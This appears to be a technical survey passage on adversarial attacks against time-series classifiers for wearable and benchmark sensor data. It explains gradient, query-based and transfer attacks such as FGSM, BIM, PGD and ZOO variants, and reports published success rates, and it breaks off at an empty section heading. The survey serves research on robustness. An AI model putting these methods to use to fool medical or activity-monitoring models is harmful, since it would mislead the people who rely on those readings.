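# Adversarial attacks on time-series sensor data

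## Sensor windows, the models that read them, and how a gradient attack works

An adversarial attack on time-series sensor data is a small, calculated change to a stream of sensor readings that makes a machine-learning model misclassify it. Phones, watches and medical patches record motion or the heart's electrical activity, and models use these readings to identify what a person is doing, who the person is, or whether the heart is beating normally. An attacker who can alter the readings slightly and knows whether to raise or lower each one can often change the model's output while the signal still looks much the same.

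Researchers first studied the effect in image classifiers. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gave a method that computes such a change in one pass through the network, and many later attacks refine it. Time series got little attention for several years. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Time Series Classification* (Ismail Fawaz, Forestier and colleagues, 2019) applied the image methods to one-dimensional signals and cited only one earlier attempt, which had fooled a nearest-neighbour classifier on a single simulated dataset.

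A gradient attack uses almost the same mathematics on signals as on images, but the input numbers represent very different things. Their meaning depends on the steps between the sensor and the model.

### From a reading to a label

Accelerometers and gyroscopes are inertial sensors. An accelerometer measures acceleration along three perpendicular axes, and a gyroscope measures rotation. Activity recognition is the task of inferring what a person is doing from such readings. *A Public Domain Dataset for Human Activity Recognition Using Smartphones* (Anguita, Ghio and colleagues, 2013) describes one of the most widely used public datasets for this task. Thirty volunteers aged 19 to 48 were asked to walk, climb stairs, descend stairs, sit, stand and lie down with a Samsung phone at the waist.

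The phone sampled each axis 50 times a second. To reduce noise, the researchers applied a median filter, which replaces each reading with the middle value of its neighbourhood, and then a low-pass filter, which suppresses variation above 20 Hz (20 cycles a second). The low-pass filter removes little information about movement, since 99% of the energy of human body motion lies below 15 Hz. Another filter, with a cutoff of 0.3 Hz, separated the steady pull of gravity from body movement.

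A classifier of this kind needs inputs of one fixed length, so the next step is to cut the stream into windows. Anguita and colleagues chose windows of 2.56 seconds, each overlapping the next by half. At 50 readings a second, each window holds 128 readings per axis. They reasoned that a window should preferably hold a full walking cycle of two steps. An average person takes at least 1.5 steps a second, and they wanted the method to work for people who walk at half that pace too. (At 0.75 steps a second, two steps take 2.67 seconds, so the window is slightly too short for the slowest walkers.) The number 128 is also a power of two, which suits the fast Fourier transform. According to the data's download page, the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Human Activity Recognition Using Smartphones* (2012), the dataset contains 10,299 windows. Three accelerometer axes of 128 readings give 384 numbers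 per window.

Those numbers are in units of g, the acceleration of gravity, according to the notes that Reyes-Ortiz, Anguita and colleagues supply with *Human Activity Recognition Using Smartphones Dataset*. Networks train more easily on inputs of similar magnitude, so most pipelines rescale the data, and two conventions are in use. Sah and Ghasemzadeh (2020), in *Adversarial Transferability in Wearable Sensor Systems*, mapped the smallest and largest values in their data to −1 and 1. Others subtract the mean and divide by the standard deviation, which gives every channel unit variance. *A wearable IMU-based framework for daily physical activity recognition and energy expenditure* describes this second convention (an IMU, or inertial measurement unit, is a package of inertial sensors), with the mean and standard deviation taken from the training data alone. Scaling determines the units in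 which attack papers report the size of a perturbation.

The scaled window then enters the model, often a one-dimensional convolutional network. Its basic part is a filter, a short set of weights that slides along the time axis. At each position t it multiplies the readings under it by its weights, adds them up and applies a simple non-linear function. With the common choice of setting negative sums to zero, the output is

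h(t) = max(0, b + Σ w(c, k) · x(c, t + k)),

where the sum runs over the axes c and the positions k inside the filter, and b is a constant. Because the same weights apply at every t, one filter can detect the jolt of a footfall wherever it lands in the window.

*LightHARNet for smartphone sensor-based human activity recognition using lightweight depthwise attention convolution* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows how the layers fit together. The network takes nine channels of 128 readings: total acceleration, body acceleration and angular velocity, on three axes each. A first convolution turns the nine channels into 32 feature channels, and three further blocks widen these to 64, 96 and 128. A pooling step after the first block halves the time axis from 128 positions to 64. Near the end, global average pooling replaces each channel with its mean over time, and a linear layer converts the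 128 means into six raw scores, called logits, one per activity. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one, and the activity with the highest probability becomes the label. Most of the network's errors confuse sitting with standing, two classes that are close together even without an attack.

Training such a network means lowering a loss J(x, y), usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the true label y. Backpropagation computes how J responds to a small change in each weight, and training adjusts the weights to reduce J. The same algorithm can compute how J responds to a small change in each of the 384 readings. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, describe the attacker's idea as keeping the weights fixed and using the gradient to update the input.

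### The size of a change, the goal and the access

An adversarial example is an input x' = x + δ that the model misclassifies although its true label is the same as that of x. The added signal δ is called the perturbation. The size of δ must be limited, because otherwise an attacker could replace a whole window of walking with a recording of sitting, and a model that classifies the result as sitting would be correct.

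Researchers usually set the limit with one of three norms, which Carlini and Wagner (2016) define in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. L0 counts the values that differ between x and x'. L2 is the Euclidean length of δ, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. L∞ is the largest change to any single value. If an attacker shifts one reading by 0.05, L0 is 1, and L2 and L∞ are both 0.05. If the attacker shifts all 384 readings by 0.05 up or down, L∞ stays at 0.05, while L0 rises to 384 and L2 to about 0.98. The budget, ε, is the largest change the attacker may make to any single reading, in the units of the scaled data, so it limits L∞ unless an author names another measure.

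Carlini and Wagner concede that no norm measures human perception perfectly, and they were writing about images, which a viewer can check by eye. Norms match perception less closely for motion signals. A jagged perturbation and a smooth one can have the same L∞ norm but look quite different on a plot, and a recording that runs slightly late has a large L2 distance from the original even though it describes the same movement.

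Attackers also have different goals. An untargeted attack on a window of walking data succeeds if the model gives any of the five other labels. A targeted attack must produce a specific one, such as "sitting", which is harder. Papernot and colleagues add a weaker goal, lowering the model's confidence in the right answer.

The attacker's access to the model matters at least as much. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model completely, including its weights, and can compute gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most submit inputs and see outputs. In *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) distinguish attacks that need the model's probabilities or logits from those that need only the final label. They argue that deployed systems rarely reveal these scores, so label-only attacks matter most in practice.

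A black-box attacker can also use transfer, which occurs when an adversarial example computed on one model works against another. The attacker trains a substitute model, attacks it with full access, and submits the resulting examples to the target. Sah and Ghasemzadeh point out that wearables complicate this, because the substitute's training data may come from different people, a different brand of sensor, or a device worn on the chest instead of the wrist.

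### The fast gradient sign method

Write gᵢ for the derivative of the loss with respect to reading i. If the window changes by a small δ, the loss changes by roughly the sum of all the products gᵢδᵢ. The attacker wants that sum as large as possible while no δᵢ exceeds ε in size. Each product can be maximised on its own: set δᵢ to +ε where gᵢ is positive and to −ε where it is negative. The magnitudes of the derivatives drop out and only their signs remain. This is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, of Goodfellow and colleagues:

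x' = x + ε · sign(∇J(x, y)).

The targeted form reverses the sign and replaces the true label with the desired one, t, so that the step lowers the loss for the wrong answer:

x' = x − ε · sign(∇J(x, t)).

Either way, the attack requires one backward pass, which Ismail Fawaz and colleagues note is fast enough to generate adversarial time series in real time. The attacker does not need the true label and can use the model's prediction on the clean window instead. The two are identical when the model classifies that window correctly.

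A linear model explains most of why changing each reading by a few hundredths can matter. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of the 384 readings in a window, every weight is +0.01 or −0.01, and a positive score means "walking". The attacker has a budget of 0.05 per reading and uses all of it to push each reading against the sign of its weight. Each push lowers the score by 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005, and the 384 pushes together lower it by 0.192.

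If a coin toss decides the direction of each push instead, the perturbation has the same size on every reading, but the contributions mostly cancel. Their sum is zero on average, with a standard deviation of 0.0005 × √384, or about 0.0098. The calculated perturbation therefore moves the score √384, or about 19.6, times as far as a typical random one. The attack flips a window that sits 0.1 above the decision boundary, while random noise of the same amplitude would flip it only if the sum fell about ten standard deviations below zero.

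The gradient attack's advantage over random signs grows with the length of the window. With n readings and weights of average size m, Goodfellow and colleagues calculate that the attack moves the score by εmn. Random signs move it by only about εm√n because their contributions partly cancel. The attack's advantage is therefore about √n, although the largest change to any one reading is still ε. This is about 5 for a series of 24 values and 11 for one axis of 128 readings. The windows in *CAPTURE-24*, a large dataset from wrist-worn trackers, hold ten seconds of three axes at 100 Hz, which makes 3,000 readings and an advantage of 55. Longer windows may lead a model to learn smaller weights, but that shrinks both effects equally and leaves their ratio unchanged. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues found that networks trained on short series were harder to fool, which fits this pattern.

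The attack changes the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, while random signs change it by about ε times the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The ratio between the two reaches √n only when all the weights have the same size. If a model's score depends on only 24 of the 384 readings, the ratio is at most about 5, however long the window is.

Real networks are not linear, and researchers dispute whether the argument applies to them. Goodfellow and colleagues thought it does, because designers choose components that behave almost linearly, which makes networks easier to train. On images of handwritten digits, with pixels scaled to [0, 1] and ε = 0.25, their method made one neural network misclassify 89.4% of the altered images. A second network, which they had trained with random noise of ±ε on every pixel, still misclassified 86.2%, so training with random noise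 gave it almost no protection against the attack.

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) presents evidence against the linear account. Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning they divide the input space into regions and act as a different linear function in each. If the linear account held strictly, an input and its FGSM counterpart would share a region, but they lay in different ones, with more bends along the FGSM direction than along a random direction. Carlini and Wagner traced the straight line from an image to its adversarial version and found that the target's logit rose almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9. The two findings are compatible because the logit can rise steadily along a path that crosses many bends. The sum over n readings probably explains why tiny changes accumulate, but it does not predict how far a given network's score will move.

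### Many small steps

The bends do have a practical consequence. The gradient at the original window becomes a poorer guide as the attacker moves away from it, so it pays to take a short step, compute the gradient again, and continue. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, introduced this as the basic iterative method, or BIM. It starts at x₀ = x and repeats

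xₙ₊₁ = clip(xₙ + α · sign(∇J(xₙ, y))),

where α is the step size and the clipping pulls every reading back to within ε of its original value. With ε = 0.05 and α = 0.01, a reading that starts at 0.30 can drift for as many steps as the attacker likes, but it ends between 0.25 and 0.35. Implementations commonly clip a second time, to keep values inside the valid range of the data. The targeted version again reverses the sign and uses the label t.

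Kurakin and colleagues compared the single-step FGSM with the repeated-step BIM on 50,000 photographs. BIM produced finer perturbations and fooled the classifier more often, up to a perturbation limit of about 48 on the 0 to 255 pixel scale. Above that limit BIM stopped improving, while FGSM kept lowering the accuracy by adding so much noise that people couldn't recognize the pictures either.

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, is usually the same loop with a random starting point inside the budget. The random start helps when gradients near the original input are misleading, and the attacker can repeat the process and keep the best result. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, tested how much the starting point matters by running PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended in many different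 places, but their final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. From this they conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients will not find perturbations much more damaging than those PGD finds. They allow that isolated, more damaging perturbations may exist that gradients do not lead to. Their experiments used digits and small photographs, so applying the conjecture to accelerometer windows is an extrapolation.

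### Attacks with other aims or less access

FGSM, BIM and PGD try to increase the model's loss as much as possible within a fixed limit on the size of the perturbation. DeepFool (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted label. It treats the model as linear around the current point, steps to the nearest decision boundary under that approximation, and repeats until the label changes. On digits and small photographs, its perturbations were about a fifth the size of FGSM's in L2 norm.

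The saliency map attack of Papernot and colleagues limits the number of input values it changes, a count known as L0. It uses the Jacobian, the table of derivatives of every output with respect to every input, to find the inputs that raise the target class's output and lower the others, then changes those few by a large amount. On handwritten digits, it produced the chosen label 97% of the time while changing an average of 4.02% of the pixels. The same share of a 384-reading window would be about 15 readings, which might well appear as spikes on a plot.

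Carlini and Wagner's attack minimises the size of δ plus a constant c times a penalty that stays positive until the target class's logit exceeds all others. A search over c finds the smallest value that still produces a successful attack. The attack is slower than FGSM, but it succeeded on every image against defensive distillation, a training method that had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%.

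The Boundary Attack of Brendel and colleagues uses only the model's final label. It starts from a heavily altered input that the model already misclassifies and takes random steps along the decision boundary, keeping only those that bring the input closer to the original while it remains misclassified. On image networks, its final perturbations were about as small as those of the gradient attacks, but every step requires at least one query to the model.

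### What a budget means in physical units

All these methods work on the filtered and scaled window that the network receives, so finding a perturbation's size at the sensor requires undoing the scaling. If a pipeline maps ±2 g to [−1, 1], each scaled unit equals 2 g, and a budget of 0.05 allows a change of up to 0.1 g per reading. On data scaled to unit variance, a budget of 0.1 is a tenth of a standard deviation, and its size in g depends on how much the person was moving. The table shows a few cases, with illustrative standard deviations in the last two rows.

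| Scaling | ε | Largest change to one reading |
|---|---|---|
| ±2 g to [−1, 1] | 0.05 | 0.1 g |
| ±2 g to [0, 1] | 0.05 | 0.2 g |
| ±8 g to [−1, 1] | 0.05 | 0.4 g |
| Unit variance, lively axis (deviation 0.3 g) | 0.1 | 0.03 g |
| Unit variance, nearly still axis (deviation 0.02 g) | 0.1 | 0.002 g |

Tilting a level accelerometer by six degrees shifts the reading on a horizontal axis by about 0.1 g, and a wearer would hardly notice such a tilt. But a tilt shifts all the readings together, whereas the sign method can switch from +0.1 g to −0.1 g between one reading and the next, a fiftieth of a second later, which looks more like vibration than a change of posture. A change of 0.1 g is also large relative to the sensor's precision. A 12-bit accelerometer with a range of ±2 g resolves steps of about 0.001 g, so 0.1 g spans about a hundred of them. By comparison, Goodfellow and colleagues used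 ε = 0.007 for photographs because it matched the smallest step in an 8-bit image.

Min-max scaling also makes the physical change that ε allows depend on the most extreme readings in the dataset. If one volunteer drops the phone and the range grows from ±2 g to ±8 g, the same ε allows four times the physical change in every volunteer's windows.

Success rates at different scalings therefore cannot be compared directly, even when the values of ε are similar. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues set ε to 0.1 for their time series. In their comparison of model types, Sah and Ghasemzadeh scaled the data to [−1, 1] and set ε to 0.5, a quarter of the full range. They also perturbed 45 summary statistics of each window instead of the sensor readings. These statistics constrain one another (a mean cannot exceed a maximum, for example), but FGSM ignores those constraints, so some of the altered inputs may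 not match any signal an accelerometer could record.

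## Attacks on 85 benchmark time series datasets

In a 2019 study, Ismail Fawaz and colleagues ran the first broad test of image attacks on one-dimensional signals, using all 85 datasets in the 2015 release of the UCR archive. The archive, named after the University of California, Riverside, contains labelled series such as heartbeats, engine noise, food spectra, household electricity use and simulated curves. Its 2018 release has 128 datasets. *CADENCE* (2026), a paper on a newer classifier, reports that the archive's single-channel, fixed-length datasets have series of dozens to thousands of readings and between two and 60 classes.

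### One network and one budget

The researchers attacked a residual network, a convolutional network with shortcuts that add a block's input to its output. It has three blocks of three convolutional layers, with filters 8, 5 and 3 readings long in each block. It then averages 128 feature channels over time and turns the averages into class probabilities. At the time, its accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of the best classifier on the archive, an ensemble of 35 methods. The researchers trained one network per dataset, perturbed only the test series, and set ε to 0.1 for every dataset.

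The single-step FGSM reduced accuracy by 43.2% on average, and the repeated-step BIM by 56.89%. The wording is ambiguous, but these figures are probably percentage points rather than shares of the original accuracy. On the Beef dataset, which has 30 test samples, the two attacks reduced accuracy by 56.7% and 66.7%, matching 17 and 20 fewer correct classifications out of 30. A 56.7% reduction relative to the original accuracy would be possible only if the network had originally classified all 30 samples correctly, in which case both measures would give the same figure.

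Accuracy fell on every dataset except DiatomSizeReduction, the smallest in the archive, where the network had overfitted and was only 30% accurate before the attack.

The Ham dataset contains measurements of Spanish and French cured hams. BIM reversed most of the network's answers on it, cutting accuracy from 80% to 21%. Guessing between the two classes would give about 50%. When the researchers plotted the network's 128 averaged features for each ham in two dimensions, the altered samples had moved towards the other class. On the Coffee dataset, where the task is to tell Arabica beans from the cheaper Robusta, FGSM alone reduced accuracy from 100% to 50%.

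These food datasets contain spectra, so their readings are ordered by wavelength rather than time. A fraudster would have to alter the recorded spectrum after the instrument measured it.

The vehicle data are closer to wearable sensor data. Each series in FordA consists of 500 measurements of engine noise, and the task is to detect whether a certain fault symptom is present. FGSM lowered accuracy by 57.9 percentage points and BIM by 70.2. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues compare this with the diesel emissions scandal, in which several carmakers were suspected of gaming laboratory tests. A carmaker that wanted to hide a fault would control both the sensors and the software, so it could realistically have the full access these attacks require.

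As the perturbation budget ε increased on FordA, BIM reduced accuracy almost to zero, but FGSM became less effective. A larger budget cannot make FGSM less effective against a linear model, so the network's nonlinearity matters at larger budgets on this dataset.

To test transfer, the researchers took the series they had altered to fool the residual network and ran them through a fully convolutional network (FCN). The FCN's accuracy fell by 38.2 points under FGSM and 42.8 under BIM, so most of the damage carried over. However, the conditions favoured the attacker because both networks had learned from the same training data and both use filters of 8, 5 and 3 readings followed by an average over time. An outsider who has to guess the architecture and collect other data should expect a smaller drop in accuracy.

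### Why some datasets resisted

ItalyPowerDemand was the second hardest dataset to attack. Its series are the shortest in the archive, each with 24 readings of electricity demand that the network must assign to the winter or summer half of the year. The researchers show one series for which FGSM could change the network's prediction only with ε at 0.3 or more. They attribute the dataset's resistance to its short series, which give an attacker fewer readings to perturb.

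A longer series does not necessarily allow a larger total push. In the linear example, the 500 readings of FordA allow a push about 21 times as large as the 24 readings of ItalyPowerDemand, but this assumes weights of equal size in both networks. The residual network averages its features over time, so each position counts for 1/500 of the average for FordA and 1/24 for ItalyPowerDemand. If the attacker shifts a feature by the same amount at every position, the average moves by that amount whatever the length of the series.

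Length may also matter because averaging over more positions cancels more of the random variation in a signal. A network trained on long series can therefore rely on fainter differences between classes, which a smaller perturbation can hide. If the variation is independent from one reading to the next, the budget needed to fool the network would shrink with the square root of the length. Going from 24 to 500 readings would shrink it by a factor of about 4.6, much less than the 21-fold increase in length. The threshold of 0.3 for one electricity demand series is compatible with this but can't confirm it, since the two datasets differ in much more than length. A better test would cut one long dataset to several lengths and retrain the network on each.

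Some simulated datasets also resisted attack. Three of the archive's six (CBF, Two_Patterns and synthetic_control) were among the six hardest datasets to attack. If simulation made no difference, three or more would be in that group only about four times in a thousand, although the researchers noticed the pattern after seeing the results. They suggest that people designed these classes to look different, so changes too small for people to notice are not enough to change the label. That is plausible for curves that differ in overall shape, but it doesn't explain the other three simulated datasets. The distance between classes is therefore probably a better predictor of resistance than whether the data are simulated.

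### What a single ε can show

Most series in this version of the archive are scaled to zero mean and unit variance, so ε = 0.1 is a tenth of a standard deviation. Keeping ε fixed allows a fair comparison of FGSM and BIM, which attack the same networks with the same limit. It also shows that the weakness is not limited to one sensor or kind of signal.

A single budget of ε = 0.1 is much less useful for ranking datasets by risk. A jagged change of that size, a tenth of a standard deviation, could disappear in engine noise but stand out on a smooth spectrum. It may also be trivial in one dataset but a large part of the difference between classes in another. Averaging across datasets gives 30 beef samples as much weight as a test set with thousands of series. A network that withstands ε = 0.1 might also fail at 0.12, so testing at one budget is not enough to measure how much change each network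 can tolerate.

### Attacking a copy of the target

FGSM and BIM need gradients from the model or a similar one. In *Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Time Series Classification*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023) criticise earlier work on time series for typically making the unrealistic assumption, in their view, that the attacker can see the model's details. Some classifiers, such as the nearest-neighbour classifier with dynamic time warping, have no usable gradient. This classifier compares a series with those in the training data, stretching parts of either series to align them, and gives it the label of the closest match.

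Karim, Majumdar and Darabi (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Time Series*, attack a copy of the target model. The attacker collects series similar to those the target handles and has the target label each one. In the experiments, these were half of each dataset's test portion, which the target had not seen in training. The attacker then trains a small convolutional network, the student, to reproduce the target's labels. This copying, known as distillation, gives the attacker a model with gradients.

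The attacker then trains a second network, the transformation network, to alter the series. It takes a series and the student's gradient for a chosen wrong class, and outputs a changed series. One part of its training loss penalises the squared difference from the original. The other compares the student's output on the changed series with a desired output, made by setting the chosen class to 1.5 times the highest original probability and then rescaling so that the probabilities sum to 1. Suppose the student gives three classes probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the attacker wants the second. The attacker replaces 0.3 with 0.9 and rescales, which gives about 0.38, 0.56 and 0.06. The other classes keep their order, which helps to limit the distortion.

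Finally, the attacker submits the changed series to the real target. Karim and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the target classified the original series correctly and misclassified the changed one.

The tests covered 42 UCR datasets of sensor and physiological signals, with an FCN and the nearest-neighbour classifier as targets. On FordA, the attack produced 796 adversarial examples against the FCN with full access to the model and 103 with labels alone. Against the nearest-neighbour classifier, the counts were 247 and 249. Across all datasets, the results for that classifier did not differ significantly between the two levels of access, as expected, because both attacks on it go through a student model. The FCN was the easier target for an attacker with full access, but with labels alone it yielded fewer adversarial examples than the nearest-neighbour classifier on most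 datasets.

Karim and colleagues conclude that all 42 datasets were susceptible, but this result depends on which class the attacker targets. On the Trace dataset, three of the four combinations of attack and classifier had no successes when the target was the first class. Targeting the second class produced between 1 and 37 successes.

The perturbations were also fairly large. An FGSM perturbation with ε = 0.1 has a mean squared error of 0.01, while the label-only attack on FordA had an error of 0.113, or a typical change of about 0.34 per reading. On ItalyPowerDemand, the attack with full access to the FCN found 182 adversarial examples with a typical change of 0.46. If both studies used the same scaling, this large change is consistent with the high budget that Ismail Fawaz and colleagues needed on that dataset.

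The transformation network also worked on the other half of the test data without retraining. Attacking a new series requires only computing the student model's gradient and running the transformation network once, so a small portable device could do it. A year later, *Adversarial Attacks on Multivariate Time Series* (2020) applied the same approach to 18 datasets with several channels.

### Estimating gradients from queries

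An attacker who can see the model's probabilities can do without a copy. The method known as ZOO (zeroth-order optimisation) estimates the gradient by raising one reading by a small amount h, lowering it by h, and comparing the outputs:

gᵢ ≈ (f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x − h·eᵢ)) / 2h,

where f measures how far the attack still is from success and eᵢ selects reading i. Each estimate costs two queries, so one complete gradient for a window of 384 readings costs 768. ZOO avoids computing the complete gradient by picking readings at random and updating them one at a time.

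Shen, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *Query-Efficient and Imperceptible Attacks on Multivariate Time Series DNN Models*, found that ZOO often wastes its queries on time series. Its usual step, h = 0.0001, frequently produces an estimated gradient of exactly zero, which tells the attacker nothing. They propose three changes:

- Ada-ZOO starts with a much larger h, such as 6, and tries smaller values when the estimate is zero.
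- ZOO-L0 takes a perturbation that already works, removes its smallest entry and adjusts the others to compensate. It repeats this until the attack fails or the perturbation's L2 norm exceeds 1.1 times its original value.
- ZOO-MWU (for multiplicative weight update) gives each reading a weight that reflects how much it has helped so far, and spends queries on the readings with the highest weights. When it attacks many series in a row, it also uses the successful perturbations from earlier ones.

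Shen and colleagues tested these attacks on ten combinations of data and model, including ones for activity recognition, brain signals, speech and driving. All the attacks were targeted and limited to 2,000 queries each. ZOO succeeded 50% of the time, and AutoZOOM, a later method that estimates all the derivatives at once, succeeded 60% of the time. Ada-ZOO reached 72%, ZOO-L0 71% and ZOO-MWU 74%, while combining all three reached 76%.

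The paper's headline figures, up to 51% higher success and 25% fewer queries, come from different comparisons. Compared with ZOO, the combined attack had a 51% higher success rate in relative terms, a gain of 26 percentage points, and used 29% fewer queries. Compared with AutoZOOM, its success rate was 26% higher in relative terms, and it used 25% fewer queries. Its perturbations were 84% smaller than AutoZOOM's in L2 norm but slightly larger than ZOO's, so part of the gain over ZOO came from changing the signal more.

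The number of queries required still limits such attacks. In *Concealed Adversarial attacks on neural networks for sequential data*, Sokerin, Anikin and colleagues (2025) tried SimBA, which adds random changes one by one and relies only on the model's output. Against some of their models, it needed too many iterations to be practical. Limiting or monitoring queries would make these attacks harder still, but would do little against an attacker who already has a good copy of the model.

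### Newer classifiers

The 2019 scores come from a network that is no longer the state of the art. One newer family of classifiers began with *ROCKET* (2019), which passes a series through many random convolutional filters and trains only a linear classifier on the results. *MINIROCKET* (Dempster, Schmidt and Webb, 2020) made the method almost deterministic and fast enough to train and test on 109 UCR datasets in under ten minutes.

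These filters are untrained, and each filter's output is summarised by the proportion of values above zero. Neither feature seems to offer much protection against attack, although the proportion has a derivative of zero almost everywhere, so a gradient attack needs a smooth substitute for it. Gu, Zhong and colleagues (2025) ran seven white-box attacks on heartbeat, gesture and speech data in *Towards Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks for Time Series Classification*. The attacks succeeded between 70% and 92% of the time against MiniRocket, nearly the same range as against two deep convolutional models.

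The size of Gu and colleagues' perturbations is less clear. They give a budget of 0.25 but also report L2 norms of up to 24. If the budget limits the change to each reading, a norm of 24 would require a series of more than 9,000 readings, far longer than those in the archive. Their results show that MiniRocket can be fooled, but they can't be compared with results at ε = 0.1.

Transformers are also vulnerable, including PatchTST, which cuts a series into short patches and relates them using attention. In *GENADA*, Baronov, Vorobev and colleagues (2026) attacked PatchTST, a recurrent network and a convolutional network with perturbation budgets of 0.3 to 0.4. The table gives the percentage of predictions that changed, first under FGSM and then under a ten-step version.

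| Target | PowerCons | GunPoint | Strawberry |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchTST (transformer) | 38.2 / 67.4 | 87.6 / 96.9 | 62.9 / 89.3 |
| ResCNN (convolutional) | 38.2 / 88.7 | 6.4 / 98.9 | 22.7 / 96.9 |
| LSTM (recurrent) | 36.1 / 11.3 | 53.3 / 82.0 | 82.4 / 87.3 |

Under the ten-step attack, the transformer was slightly more robust than the convolutional network on all three datasets, but at least two thirds of its predictions still changed. The table also shows that results from a single attack can be misleading. On GunPoint, the convolutional network looks very robust against FGSM, but the ten-step attack fools it almost every time. On PowerCons, the recurrent network seems to resist the ten-step attack, but FGSM does better with the same budget range, which suggests that the longer attack got stuck. A trained generator of perturbations, also from Baronov and colleagues, changed 67.4% of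 that network's predictions.

*Lightweight Defense Against Adversarial Attacks in Time Series Classification* (Han, 2025) is the closest recent counterpart to the 2019 study. It attacks an undefended InceptionTime, an ensemble of convolutional networks, on all 128 UCR datasets, changing each reading by at most 0.1 standard deviations. Accuracy fell from 82.3% to 48.6% under FGSM, 45.3% under BIM and 43.7% under PGD. BIM lowered accuracy by 37 points, compared with 57 points in the 2019 study, but the network, datasets and attack settings all differ, so the gap doesn't prove that newer networks are more robust.

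Plain attacks that fool a classifier can often still be detected. Sokerin and colleagues ran iterated FGSM against four architectures, including PatchTST and S4, a model that carries a running state along the series. They also trained a second network to recognise altered series. The attack reduced the classifiers' average F1 score, a measure that combines precision and recall, to about 0.14, but the detector found the altered series with an F1 score of about 0.76. Gu and colleagues argue that changes are harder to hide in a time series than in a photograph because changing one reading is like changing a whole row or column of pixels.

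## Activity recognition from body-worn accelerometers

In *Adar*, Sah and Ghasemzadeh (2019) were among the first to attack activity recognition from wearable inertial sensors. Simple attacks cut one neural network's accuracy from 95.1% to 3.4%, which is worse than random guessing among 20 activities, and a convolutional network's from 93.1% to 16.8%. Adversarial training raised the first network's robustness to such attacks by 49.1% in the worst case but lowered accuracy on clean data by 13.2%.

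An attacker without the weights of a commercial wearable's model would probably rely on adversarial examples that transfer from another model. Sah and Ghasemzadeh (2020) tested how well such examples transfer when the attacker's model differs from the target in its algorithm, the people who supplied the data, the sensor position, or the dataset. A journal version, *Adversarial Transferability in Embedded Sensor Systems* (2024), reports the same experiments with a fuller definition of success.

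They used three public datasets:

| Dataset | People | Activities | Windows | Where the sensor sat | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCI | 30 | 6 | 10,299 | Waist | Laboratory |
| MHEALTH | 10 | 12 | 5,133 | Chest, right wrist, left ankle | Outside the laboratory |
| Daily Log | 7 | 6 | 16,434 | Wherever each person chose | Everyday routine |

All three datasets have a sampling rate of 50 Hz. The researchers kept only the accelerometer data, cut it into windows of 128 readings per axis and scaled it to [−1, 1]. They left out jumping from MHEALTH because it had too few samples. They used FGSM, BIM, the saliency map attack, the Carlini-Wagner attack and the momentum iterative method, a version of BIM that accumulates gradients over successive steps to keep a steadier direction.

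### From one model to another

For each dataset, Sah and Ghasemzadeh trained six classifiers on 45 summary statistics of each window. They computed adversarial examples on one of these, a small neural network called the source, and tested them on the other five. The budget was 0.5, and the targeted attacks tried to make the classifiers predict "sitting". The table gives the results on the UCI data in percent, with the untargeted score first.

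| Classifier | Error without attack | BIM | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network (source) | 17.95 | 99.81 / 99.32 | 100.00 / 99.95 |
| Support vector classifier | 23.62 | 84.78 / 35.00 | 7.57 / 1.41 |
| Logistic regression | 23.46 | 84.12 / 40.02 | 15.15 / 3.25 |
| Nearest neighbours | 20.90 | 86.33 / 27.56 | 7.11 / 3.67 |
| Random forest | 15.15 | 89.79 / 41.59 | 30.41 / 14.29 |
| Decision tree | 27.07 | 85.98 / 25.01 | 43.69 / 14.43 |

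The Carlini-Wagner attack succeeded against the source network every time but against the support vector classifier only 7.57% of the time. It searches for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, so its examples lie just past the source network's decision boundary and may not cross another model's. BIM keeps changing the input up to a set size limit, so its examples cross most models' boundaries. An attacker can make the Carlini-Wagner attack continue until the wrong label's score leads by a set margin, which would probably help its examples transfer to other models.

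The success scores may include errors that the classifiers make without any attack. The 2020 text defines the success score of an untargeted attack as the share of all windows that the target misclassifies. By that definition, the support vector classifier's clean errors in the table would produce a score of about 24% with no attack. The journal version counts only windows that the target classified correctly before the attack.

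The researchers appear to have excluded the initial errors, because the Carlini-Wagner attack scored only 7.57% against the support vector classifier. If the initial errors had counted as successes, even an attack that changed almost no labels would have scored about 24%. The conclusion about BIM holds under either definition of success. Even if the 84.78% includes all the initial errors, BIM must have changed the labels of at least 80% of the windows that the classifier had got right.

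Results on MHEALTH were similar, with targeted scores of up to 76.77%. On Daily Log, untargeted BIM attacks fooled the support vector classifier 52.11% of the time, and targeted ones 0.09%. Untargeted single-step FGSM attacks reached 70.65% there, although FGSM was weaker than BIM against the source network. BIM may have fitted its perturbations too closely to that network.

In 2020, Sah and Ghasemzadeh wrote that the reasons for Daily Log's resistance were unclear. The journal version attributes it to the dataset's size, its everyday setting and the lack of noise filtering. But Daily Log differs from the other two datasets in all three respects, so the experiment can't show which of them matters.

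The 2020 version also recommended nearest-neighbour classifiers and decision trees as more robust. That advice has some support for targeted attacks, but BIM's untargeted examples fooled each about 86% of the time on the UCI data. On Daily Log, BIM fooled the decision tree 79.92% of the time, the highest rate among the five targets. Examples computed for the nearest-neighbour classifier, using a substitute with gradients, fooled each of the six models 77% to 90% of the time. The journal version no longer recommends these classifiers to designers.

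### Features that no movement could produce

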